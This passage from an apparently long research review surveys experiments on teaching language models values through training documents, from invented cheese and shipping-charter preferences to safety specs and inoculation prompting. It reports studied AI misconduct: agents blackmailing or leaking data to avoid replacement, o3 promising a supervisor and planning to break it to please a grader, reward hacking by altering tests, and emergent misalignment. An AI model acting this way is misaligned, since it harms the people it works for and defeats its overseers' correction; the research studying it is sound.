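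| Documents only | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Documents, then cheese chats | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The chats aren't evidence for affordability over American values, because an assistant with either value would be equally likely to produce them. But they are strong evidence against an assistant with neither value, and the documents determine which value's probability rises more as a result.

### The same cheeses in six models

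Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models and measured whether documents and examples really strengthen each other. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, the extra effect of combining them is

interaction = T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

In the table above, the interaction for affordability is 72 − 26 − 30 + 5, or 21 percentage points. Of the twelve real measurements, covering six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest interaction for American values, at 0.16, but none for affordability. Mistral Nemo showed the reverse, with 0.20 for affordability and almost none for American values. The documents often had a strong effect by themselves. In three models, reading about American values produced more pro-American answers without the cheese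 chats than with them.

The interaction is an awkward measure, though. OLMo was one of those three models, yet its interaction for American values was positive, at 0.092. This is possible only if the cheese chats lowered the score even more in the OLMo model that had not read the documents. The interaction can also understate the documents' effect. If the documents alone raised the probability of affordability to 90% in the calculation above, the chats could add little and the interaction would be negative, even though the documents had plainly determined which value the model learned.

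That can't explain every weak result. In Llama and OLMo, training on documents about affordability and then on cheese chats did no better than training on cheese chats alone. So in Llama, the family Li and colleagues used, the American half of the finding replicated and the affordability half did not. Baines and colleagues' study is not an exact repeat, because they had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring and trained each version with only one seed, but it still makes the original result look less dependable.

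### An email agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested whether documents can prevent serious misconduct. They measured *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions to preserve itself or protect its goals. In the test, the model works as an email agent at a company and reads messages indicating that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

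The spec for this experiment gave reasons not to do so. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an AI that knows only part of a situation should distrust the argument that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending.

Each fine-tuning example was a single user message and a reply that followed the spec. In the test, the model must use tools and work through long texts, it comes across the opportunity to do harm without anyone pointing it out, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement. The examples therefore don't fully determine how a model will behave in the test, because a model could fit all of them by talking sensibly about shutdown whenever a user raises the subject.

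Some of the examples included written reasoning before the reply. The table gives the share of harmful actions for two models. The figures in brackets are Baines and colleagues' later measurements of the same released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents or fine-tuning on the spec | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
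| Documents, then fine-tuning with written reasoning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

The documents help Qwen2.5 very substantially and Qwen3 modestly, with the measured benefit for Qwen3 falling from 7 percentage points to about 3 in the new measurements. Li and colleagues also found that, on both models, training on the documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning did better than fine-tuning with written reasoning. This could help developers who would rather not train directly on a model's reasoning because they want to monitor it for signs of misconduct.

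The advantage may not last when there are many more examples. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that had read the documents did better at every number of examples, and Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same result. But with the most examples, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful actions with written reasoning and no documents. When both methods score near zero, the test is too easy to show whether the documents still help.

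The written reasoning in the examples is also language supervision, so the comparison is between two ways of giving a model reasons. With enough examples, that reasoning may have much of the same effect as the documents.

### Bare rules, explained rules and detailed rules

The documents contained both rules and reasons, so Li and colleagues tried to find out which mattered. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many more specific ones and was as long as the second, so length alone could not explain any advantage the second had over it.

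Explanations and extra detail both reduced harmful actions in the email test. Their effects differed more on *policy misuse*, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm.

| Model | Bare rules | More detailed rules | Explained rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

This makes sense if a model that has learned the purpose of a rule is less able to argue that the rule doesn't apply. Adding more rules still leaves some cases that no rule covers.

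A later comparison did not find the same advantage. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three copies of a 20-billion-parameter model, each on a different constitution, a document that plays the same role as a model spec. All three constitutions contained rules about avoiding harm, being honest, not cheating on evaluations, and favouring certain cheeses and America. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other rules from American interests. The models learned to repeat these reasons when asked about a choice, with the second citing its constitution and the third citing benefits to America. But the three models differed little on tests of misalignment, honesty and capability.

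The two studies may have reached different results because they used different kinds of reasons. Li and colleagues' explanations dealt with the temptations the model would meet in the test, such as acting to avoid being shut down. "Be honest, because that serves American interests" helps a model much less in deciding what honesty requires in an unfamiliar case. This is a guess, because the two groups also used different models and training methods, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution. Their result does show that a model can learn to give a reason for a rule without following the rule any better.

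### Reasons inside the examples

Developers can also put the reasons into the examples themselves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations, in all of which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new replies with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant resisted in these transcripts too, but more of its replies discussed ethics and values. Training on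 the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

The examples demonstrated the same good conduct in both cases, so the conduct alone can't account for the difference. Nor can the amount of data, since the researchers got similar results when they cut the sets to 8,000 transcripts each. The better replies may have differed in other ways than the reasons they gave, but reasons are the most visible difference. (They appeared in the reply itself, because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.)

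In a more surprising dataset, the user, not the AI, faces an ethical problem, and the assistant gives advice. In one example, an engineer at a power grid asks how far automated defences against hackers should be allowed to act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold and talks through what the people responsible should consider. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct as much as training on a dataset 28 times larger in which the AI itself faced temptation.

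The effect of the advice depended heavily on the last stage of its preparation, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution for it. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, about 19 times higher than with it. Conversations about ethical problems were therefore not enough to produce the lower rate. Nearly all the difference came from what the assistant said in them, although a rewrite can change tone and thoroughness as well as reasons.

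Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment of many other kinds of misconduct. Training on advice improved the results, but training on near-copies of the original test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Like the agents in CoinRun, it did well in familiar situations for reasons that didn't carry over fully to new ones.

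### What a model expects of an AI

Reasons may not fully explain the model's behaviour, because the AI's name also affected it. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, although it still misbehaved often. Kutasov and colleagues think safety training had partly tied good behaviour to the character "Claude", and that outside that character the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI, including how AIs behave in science fiction.

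If so, different stories should change those expectations. The researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well, followed by ordinary chat data. Misconduct fell considerably, although the stories did not involve blackmail or the other situations in the tests. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

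They also tested whether the gains lasted through reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them already trained on documents about the constitution, and rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. This is evidence that later training need not erase what a model learned from documents, but here the rewards and the documents favoured the same conduct. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns a reward. In Baines and colleagues' shipping game, even a few examples that contradicted the charter were enough to override it.

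Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. This improvement may have several causes, because Anthropic changed many parts of its training over that period and Haiku 4.5 had trained on situations much like the test. A perfect score is also weak evidence of how models behave in other situations, since Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found recent models from several companies sabotaging work or assisting fraud in new simulations.

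### Teaching traits to Gemini

Researchers outside Anthropic have had partial success with the same approach. In *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind listed desirable traits for Gemini 3 Flash. They generated documents, such as forum threads and research papers, that described Gemini as having these traits, and chats in which an assistant displayed them. They then tested the model in four settings unlike the chats, including the email test and a role-play in which the model is a therapist whose client tries to get it to endorse delusions.

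Fine-tuning on the chats improved the results in all four settings. Midtraining on the documents improved the results in most of them, and often added to the effect of the chats. But midtraining was hard to get right. The team went many weeks without a positive result, and the model often became much less capable. Starting from a model with no chat training seemed to help.

Early versions that had read the documents were better at listing the traits when asked about good principles for an AI, but they didn't yet reliably show those traits in conversation. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a model can learn about a trait without adopting it.

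The model could also learn the wrong lesson from the chats. To encourage it to take initiative only when appropriate, the team wrote examples in which it answered vague requests by asking for clarification. The model then always asked for clarification, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they were as consistent with "always ask" as with "ask when the request is unclear". A good description of a trait doesn't prevent this if the examples never include a situation where the model shouldn't display it.

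### A value, a character or a set of demonstrations

These results fit several accounts of what the models learned. They may have adopted a value, such as liking affordable things, and applied it wherever it was relevant. They may have learned a description of a character and played that character. Or the documents may have contained demonstrations of the desired behaviour, which the models copied much as they would copy examples in a chat.

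The cheese experiment gives the best evidence that the models learned a value, because they carried affordability over to art and transport. But a value in a model may not have the boundaries that its description suggests. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each affected the model's adherence to 66 values. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activity in replies that applied each value predicted them much better (0.45, where the highest possible correlation was about 0.89).

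Liu and colleagues taught values through examples, and the effects of teaching a value through documents might spread to other values differently. Their result is still a reason to be careful with the word "affordability". Two values that sound alike to a reader may be mostly unrelated inside the model, and a document that explains one of them may also teach others that its author never considered. Nobody in these studies changed an internal state to see whether the value changed with it, so the studies also don't show that the models represent affordability as a goal.

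The effect of the AI's name supports the idea that the value belongs to a character, since a value that belonged to the model as a whole should not depend on what the scenario calls the AI. Kutasov and colleagues found another sign of this: after reading the documents, models answered differently when asked what *Claude* thinks than when asked what *they* think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed such a gap. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes between learning to simulate a character, which can happen in pretraining, and binding the assistant to that character, which happens later. In these terms, the models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments seem to have learned who Claude is more completely than they learned that they are Claude.

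The order of training may matter. In an online discussion of their work, Li and colleagues explained that the cheese models were trained on the documents before they had learned that they were Llama. The models could only have connected the documents to themselves later, if at all. The models in the email test had already had chat training, because the researchers wanted to know whether the method would work on finished products. One reader worried that a model that has already learned what it is might treat such documents as a description of what its trainers want to see, and act accordingly. The documents in Højmark and colleagues' experiments worked in much this way, by changing what models believed a grader would reward. A low rate of misconduct in the email test can't rule out that the models were only doing what they thought their trainers wanted.

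Baines and colleagues also found direct evidence that demonstrations matter. They trained models on documents about all seven clauses of the shipping charter, then on examples that required only five of them. The documents raised obedience to the remaining two clauses from 19% to 53% in the larger of two models and from 26% to 37% in the smaller. Many of the documents described dispatchers working through actual cases. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models.

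A model can copy behavior that no document recommends. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about human characters, some of whom had an odd trait, such as giving careful safety advice until somebody is rude and then recommending something dangerous. The assistant picked up the trait and showed it in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues' stories about admirable AIs may have worked partly in the same way, through the characters' actions as well as the reasons given for them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs had similar effects on most chat tests, so documents may merely prime a model on a topic, whatever they say about it.

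The cheese models trained on the same chats but still differed on art and politics. Copying can't easily explain this unless the documents themselves showed an assistant making choices of that kind. In the shipping game, the benefit remained even without the worked cases for the two clauses. But the documents still contained worked cases for the other five clauses, so even those models had trained on many examples of dispatchers following the charter.

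## How later training overrides goals learned from documents

Developers keep training a language model long after training it on documents about its values. This later training may favour the same values, be unrelated to them, or favour rival ones. Baines and colleagues designed their shipping game so that they could vary the later training while keeping the documents the same.

### One run and two ways to choose a crew

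In the game, the model acts as a dispatcher and receives a docket describing a trading run and the crews bidding for it. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if its skill at least matches the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run then goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. If crews tie, the dispatcher compares the time since their last run, then their deferrals that quarter, and finally their registry rank. The charter's rules don't use cost, but a dispatcher with the rival goal ignores these rules and picks the crew with the lowest total fees.

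One training example is a five-day run for three sailors, with a difficulty of 4. All five crews have the required specialty and fewer than three runs that week, so only skill can rule a crew out.

| Crew | Skill | Fixed fees | Daily rate per sailor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 105 | 20 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 285 | 15 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 345 | 30 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 290 | 35 | 815 |
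| Aldren | 3 | 215 | 45 | 890 |

Kest is the only crew skilled enough for the run and also the cheapest, so a dispatcher with either goal sends Kest. Baines and colleagues create conflicts between the goals by changing the crews' fees. To adapt this example, suppose Kest's fixed fees rise from 105 to 350 coins, bringing its total to 650. A dispatcher that follows the charter still sends Kest, but one that maximizes profit now sends Uvara for 510.

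The 8,192 training examples present such dockets in 90 formats, including letters, tables and telegrams. In the main experiments, each answer names only the crew, without giving a reason for the choice.

### What 164 contrary examples change

The largest model in these experiments was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. When it had been trained on documents about the charter, replacing 164 of its ambiguous examples with contrary ones cut charter choices from 90% to 13%. When the documents were about profit, the same number of replacements cut cheapest choices from 92% to 46%. But the examples also affect a model trained on neither set of documents, so the documents' contribution is the difference between a model trained on them and that one. The table gives the share of conflicts in which each model followed the charter.

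| Model | Midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | With 164 examples favouring the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% |
| Gemma 27B | Unrelated text | 43% | 10% |
| Gemma 27B | Charter, 190 million tokens | 75% | 5% |
| Gemma 12B | Unrelated text | 22% | 8% |
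| Gemma 12B | Charter, 50 million tokens | 65% | 9% |

In GLM-4.5-Air, the contrary examples reduced the documents' contribution from 53 percentage points to 8. In the two Gemma models, they eliminated it. Five times as much midtraining barely helped, although the 164 contrary examples total fewer than 200,000 tokens.

Training on 164 examples that favoured the charter did not erase the effect of the documents about profit. GLM-4.5-Air went from choosing the cheapest crew in 92% of conflicts to 46%, which was still more often than it chose the charter's crew (38%). The same examples reduced the cheapest-crew choices of the model trained on unrelated text from 55% to 9%. The documents therefore made a difference of 37 points both before and after the examples. Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversed in both directions, which overstates this result. But this is their only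 clear case of resistance, and it comes from a single training run.

### Why so few examples are enough

A short calculation, which does not come from Baines and colleagues, suggests how a few examples can outweigh so many documents. Let p be the probability that the model follows the charter when the goals conflict, and let q be the share of conflict examples in training that follow the charter. If we ignore the other crews, the average loss on the conflict examples is

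loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. On ambiguous examples, both goals give the right answer, so p makes no difference to the loss.

Training only on ambiguous examples leaves p where the documents set it. When 164 examples all favour the cheapest crew, q is zero and each of them lowers p. The other 8,028 examples are ambiguous and don't raise it again, and the model is no longer training on the documents. The number of contrary examples affects how fast p falls, but not the value it would eventually reach.

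In another experiment, 10% of the examples followed the charter when it conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, 10% chose the cheapest crew in such conflicts, and the rest were ambiguous. Here q is one half, so the calculation predicts that models will approach an even split whichever documents they read. Baines and colleagues found that this mixture removed most of the documents' effect in both directions.

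Unlike the calculation, real models don't treat all conflicts alike. A charter-trained model that had seen only ambiguous examples followed the charter about as often when doing so cost more. After the contrary examples, it followed the charter much less often as the cost rose. It may have learned to weigh the charter against cost rather than drop the charter altogether.

### Contrary examples in the email test

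Documents lost less of their effect in the test where an email agent faces replacement. Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on Li and colleagues' documents about accepting shutdown, and then on nearly 10,000 chat replies. When all the replies followed the spec, the model took harmful actions 6% of the time, compared with 44% for a model not trained on the documents. When 2% of the replies went against the spec, the rates rose to 31% and 65%, so the documents lowered the rate by 34 points instead of 38.

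This protection had limits. With 20% contrary replies, the model trained on the documents took harmful actions 67% of the time, the same rate as before any training on the spec. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% of the replies were contrary. Li and colleagues had reported a more gradual rise in misconduct for Qwen2.5, but from a starting rate of about 50%, which left less room for an increase.

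The two experiments used similar numbers of contrary examples, about 200 here and 164 in the shipping game. Their effects may have differed because the shipping examples were closer to the test. The contrary dockets were almost identical to those in the conflict test, whereas the contrary replies were single answers in a chat and the test involved an agent working through a company's email. If that is the reason, a few contrary examples would override a goal mainly in situations like their own. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models and their documents gave different reasons.

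### Stated goals and actual choices

Baines and colleagues tested the charter-trained GLM-4.5-Air in conversation, with and without the contrary examples in its training. A multiple-choice quiz covered every clause of the charter. They also asked the model open questions about how it would pick a crew and about unrelated matters, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the charter's rules appeared in those answers too. In the last set of questions, the model had to choose between a rule and profit. For example, a fairness policy entitles one supplier to the next order, but another supplier is cheaper.

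Although the two versions of the model chose crews very differently, they gave similar results on all these tests, so a developer who only talked to them could not have told which was which.

The second model may have learned to choose the cheapest crew when it fills in a docket and to favour rules over profit elsewhere, rather than professing one goal while secretly holding another. Its contrary examples were all dockets with one-line answers, so training put little pressure on how it answered questions in conversation. Three-year-olds in the card sort seemed to know a rule they didn't follow, until Munakata and Yerys asked them a question that contained the same conflict as the sorting task. A similar test here would describe the skills and prices of Kest and Uvara in a conversation, then ask the model which crew it would send and why.

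Charter-trained versions of Gemma 27B had learned about the charter from documents, but they did not follow it significantly more often when the researchers prompted them to act as a dispatcher, or named the charter and told them to follow it. Only a prompt that listed the rules in full made a clear difference.

### Rules that the examples never use

Later training can also weaken a rule without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues used examples of only five of the charter's seven clauses, leaving out the weekly limit on runs and the comparison of deferrals. The examples always followed the charter, even when doing so cost more.

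Models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly whether or not they had read about the charter, so the documents added nothing for those clauses. The documents did help with the two clauses that weren't demonstrated, but Gemma 27B still chose correctly only 37% of the time (up from 26%) and GLM-4.5-Air only 53% (up from 19%), even though GLM-4.5-Air's examples had favoured the charter throughout.

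Part of this benefit depended on the worked cases in the documents. The researchers removed the worked cases for all seven charter clauses from Gemma 12B's documents and gave the model ambiguous examples. It then followed the charter in 37% of conflicts, compared with 65% after the usual documents and 22% after unrelated text. Roughly two thirds of the documents' effect therefore depended on the worked cases. Much of what looked like learning from a description may have been learning from examples inside the documents.

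The researchers found a similar weakness in a second setting, an invented programming language called Python 4. The documents about it describe eight rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons or writing AND and OR in capitals, but the fine-tuning examples use only four. The table shows how often models used the other four when a problem called for them.

| Model | No examples | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
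|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Meanwhile, use of the demonstrated rules rose to between 83% and 91%. The models may have learned from the examples that Python 4 code does not follow the other rules. Larger models forgot less, but they were also trained on more documents, so size alone may not explain the difference.

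Nearly all the evidence about competing goals comes from the shipping game, and most conditions had only one training run, so a difference as small as 13% versus 17% could be due to chance. The game is also deliberately unfamiliar, whereas a value such as honesty appears throughout a model's pretraining, which might make it harder to override than an invented charter. Baines and colleagues add that AI companies probably have better methods than the published ones.

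### Replacing examples with rewards

To test reinforcement learning, the researchers needed a model that could already reason well. They trained a version of Gemma 4 on the charter documents before it had any chat training, worked out how its weights had changed, and added those changes to the finished chat model. They then trained this model on ambiguous dockets.

When later training used supervised examples, the documents increased charter choices by 34% over a comparison model. When it used rewards and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and all the models chose the cheapest crew somewhat more often than the charter's. The rewards did not favour profit, since both goals earned the same. But a comparison model with no charter documents already chose the cheapest crew in 71% of conflicts after supervised training. The rewards may have let this existing tendency override the documents'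 effect.

When the model reasoned before it chose, the documents made a moderate difference at first, and reinforcement learning reduced it slightly. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases it could have learned only from the documents, and then chose the cheapest bid. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Or it may have combined the goals, using the charter to decide which crews were acceptable and price to choose among them. On ambiguous dockets, this combined rule earns the same reward as either goal alone.

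### Documents about how AIs behave

*Alignment Pretraining* reports more hopeful results. It compares four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differ in their training text about AI. Each test question describes a situation, such as designing a successor, and offers a good and a bad choice. The added documents, about 1% of the training text, describe AIs facing similar choices, though some questions had no matching documents.

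| What the model read | Bad choices, matching questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs that behave badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then had the same training on conversations and preferred answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the version that had been trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9% of the time on the matching questions, compared with 34% for the version that had been trained on ordinary text. Adding those documents only in the last 1% of the training before chat training worked almost as well as including them throughout.

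The later training changed some results. The version that had read about badly behaved AIs now made fewer bad choices than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has seen more of it. They also found that documents about good behaviour did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in other areas too. These models were not trained with reinforcement learning, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting on a goal over a long task.

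Researchers at OpenAI tested the same kind of documents under heavier training. They used 230,000 documents, around 340 million tokens, and a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy of the model on documents about AIs that behaved well and another on documents about AIs that behaved badly, while a third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three copies with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

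On the two-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller. They were smaller still on questions with no matching documents. Training on documents about good rather than bad AIs made little difference in five of seven chat tests, and the other two showed opposite effects. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three copies' average results did not differ significantly. For example, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did best at not falsifying logs but worst at checking long documents honestly.

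Models trained on either set of documents behaved better in some chat tests than models trained on neither, perhaps because the documents primed them on the topic. The OpenAI researchers also point out that the documents may have made models better at recognising tests, which would improve their scores without improving their values.

### Why Anthropic found more persistence

In their work on teaching Claude reasons, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but they used different documents and rewards.

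| Source | Documents | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | AIs facing dilemmas | Conversations and preferred answers, some about safety | A large effect on two-choice questions |
| OpenAI | AIs facing dilemmas | Examples and rewards for mathematics, coding and reasoning | A clear effect near the documents, little further away |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution | Chat examples, then rewards for harmless behaviour | Better conduct in several kinds of test |
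| Baines and colleagues | A shipping charter | Rewards that fit both goals | A small effect |

The rewards are the most obvious difference. Anthropic's rewards favoured the conduct the documents described, so reinforcement learning could strengthen what the model had already learned. Rewards for correct mathematics do nothing to preserve a value the model doesn't use, and in the shipping game the rewards fit a rival goal equally well.

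The documents also differ in content. Anthropic's describe Claude and explain its values at length, while those in the OpenAI experiment describe other AIs, with names such as Astra, making a particular choice. Some of Anthropic's models were also trained on chat examples of good conduct after the documents and before the training with rewards, which may have linked the described character to the assistant's own behaviour. OpenAI's models already did well on the two-choice questions without added documents, so there was less to improve.

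The results may differ less than they seem to. Anthropic measured blackmail, among other things, and blackmail was one of the few tests in which OpenAI's copies differed as expected, with those trained on documents about good AIs behaving better. To find out which difference between the studies matters most, researchers could train one model on one set of documents, then give its copies rewards that support, ignore or oppose the values in those documents. None of these four studies did this.

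Even ordinary training unrelated to a value can erode it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents meant to instil values about animals disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. They suggest that developers may have to take explicit steps to preserve such values. The dispatcher models kept their goals through much more instruction training, but they were then given thousands of dockets that could bring those goals out again.

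### Learning to follow the grader

Reinforcement learning may also change which information from its training documents a model acts on. Højmark and colleagues studied this by using documents to give copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. The documents described only what people and graders prefer and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

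Early attempts failed because models assumed that everyone agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore gave each copy two parties with opposite preferences. In one copy, the grader prefers single quotation marks and the leadership prefers double ones, and in the other copy they swap. If R is how often the model uses single quotation marks, then

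gap = logit R(grader prefers single) − logit R(grader prefers double),

where logit R means log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Since nobody has a moral reason to prefer either kind of quotation mark, the gap reflects whom the model follows.

They measured four versions of o3 from successive points in its training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests and three matters of style, grew during training whether the other party was the users, the leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed much less, so the later versions were not just more influenced by documents in general.

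The same thing happened in the promise test, where the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. The documents made a much larger difference in the late version, where the rates were 87% and 9%.

In one trial, the late version's reasoning included the documents' claim that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. The model considered admitting that it could not complete the task. It then reasoned that the grader's tests on the code would fail, so it made the promise and planned to break it. Like the dispatcher that quoted the charter and took the cheapest bid, it still had the information about the developers' wishes but did not act on it.

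Rewards for cheating had a similar effect in other models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it could earn rewards by altering the tests. On short programming problems, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's style by 33 percentage points on average and the style of Redwood's version by 86. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

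The trend in o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It was weak or uncertain in two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task, which can hide an effect. Still, the promise test shows that a model may stop following a document about what its developers want but remain very sensitive to one about what earns a reward. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader valued honesty. A model that is honest for this reason might stop being honest if it believed that nobody was grading it.

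## Naming unwanted behaviour in the training prompt

Examples can teach a model much more than the behaviour they contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a set of open questions were misaligned. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* failed to prevent it.

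A model could fit the training examples either by writing flawed code whenever somebody asks for code or by being malicious in general. Its answers to questions about other subjects show which of these it learned.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code and give a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. These models showed no broad misalignment on the same questions, but in later tests they wrote insecure code about as often as the models trained with the original requests.

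### Why the request matters

Betley and colleagues suggest that when a user has asked for flawed code, malice is no longer needed to explain why the assistant wrote it. A rough calculation, not theirs, shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant it is learning to imitate is malicious. Without being asked, a malicious assistant writes flawed code half the time and an ordinary one 1% of the time. One flawed example raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Now suppose the users ask for the flaws, and a malicious assistant complies 90% of the time and an ordinary one 80%. After two examples, the probability of malice is only 1.3%.

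As in midtraining on reasons, the words affect what a model learns from the same examples. But here they are in the prompt for every example, and the trainers remove them after training.

### Asking for Spanish to teach capital letters

In October 2025, two groups turned this effect into inoculation prompting, in which the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour only during training.

In one training example from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a user asks how many clips Natalia sold in two months, and the assistant works out the correct answer in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on many such answers learns both habits. To teach it only the capitals, the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When they then tested GPT-4.1 on other subjects without this sentence, it answered in English, often in capitals, although none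 of its training answers had been in English. When the sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

The examples fit both "speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to", and removing the sentence shows which the model has learned. The separation wasn't perfect, because asking for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 somewhat less likely to learn the capitals. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, answered in English capitals 35% of the time under one neutral prompt and 75% of the time when the prompt also asked for brevity.

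Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They used three sets of training examples: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made GPT-4.1 misaligned to some degree. Training with a single prompt that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the misalignment in every case. After this training, the models still wrote insecure code, cheated on small tasks or expressed odd tastes when the prompt was absent.

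The result for tastes is puzzling because liking a badly played recorder harms nobody. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats the examples as signs of ill intent, and that the prompt provides another explanation for them.

### Prompts that do not work

The meaning of the prompt usually matters. In training on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors failed to prevent it, as did a meaningless string of characters. Small changes in wording also mattered, and "malicious" worked better than "evil".

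One experiment suggests that the training prompt's effect depends on the word used rather than its meaning. After GPT-4.1 was trained on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love owls, it named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented this increase, and so did one about hating them, but one about loving birds had no effect.

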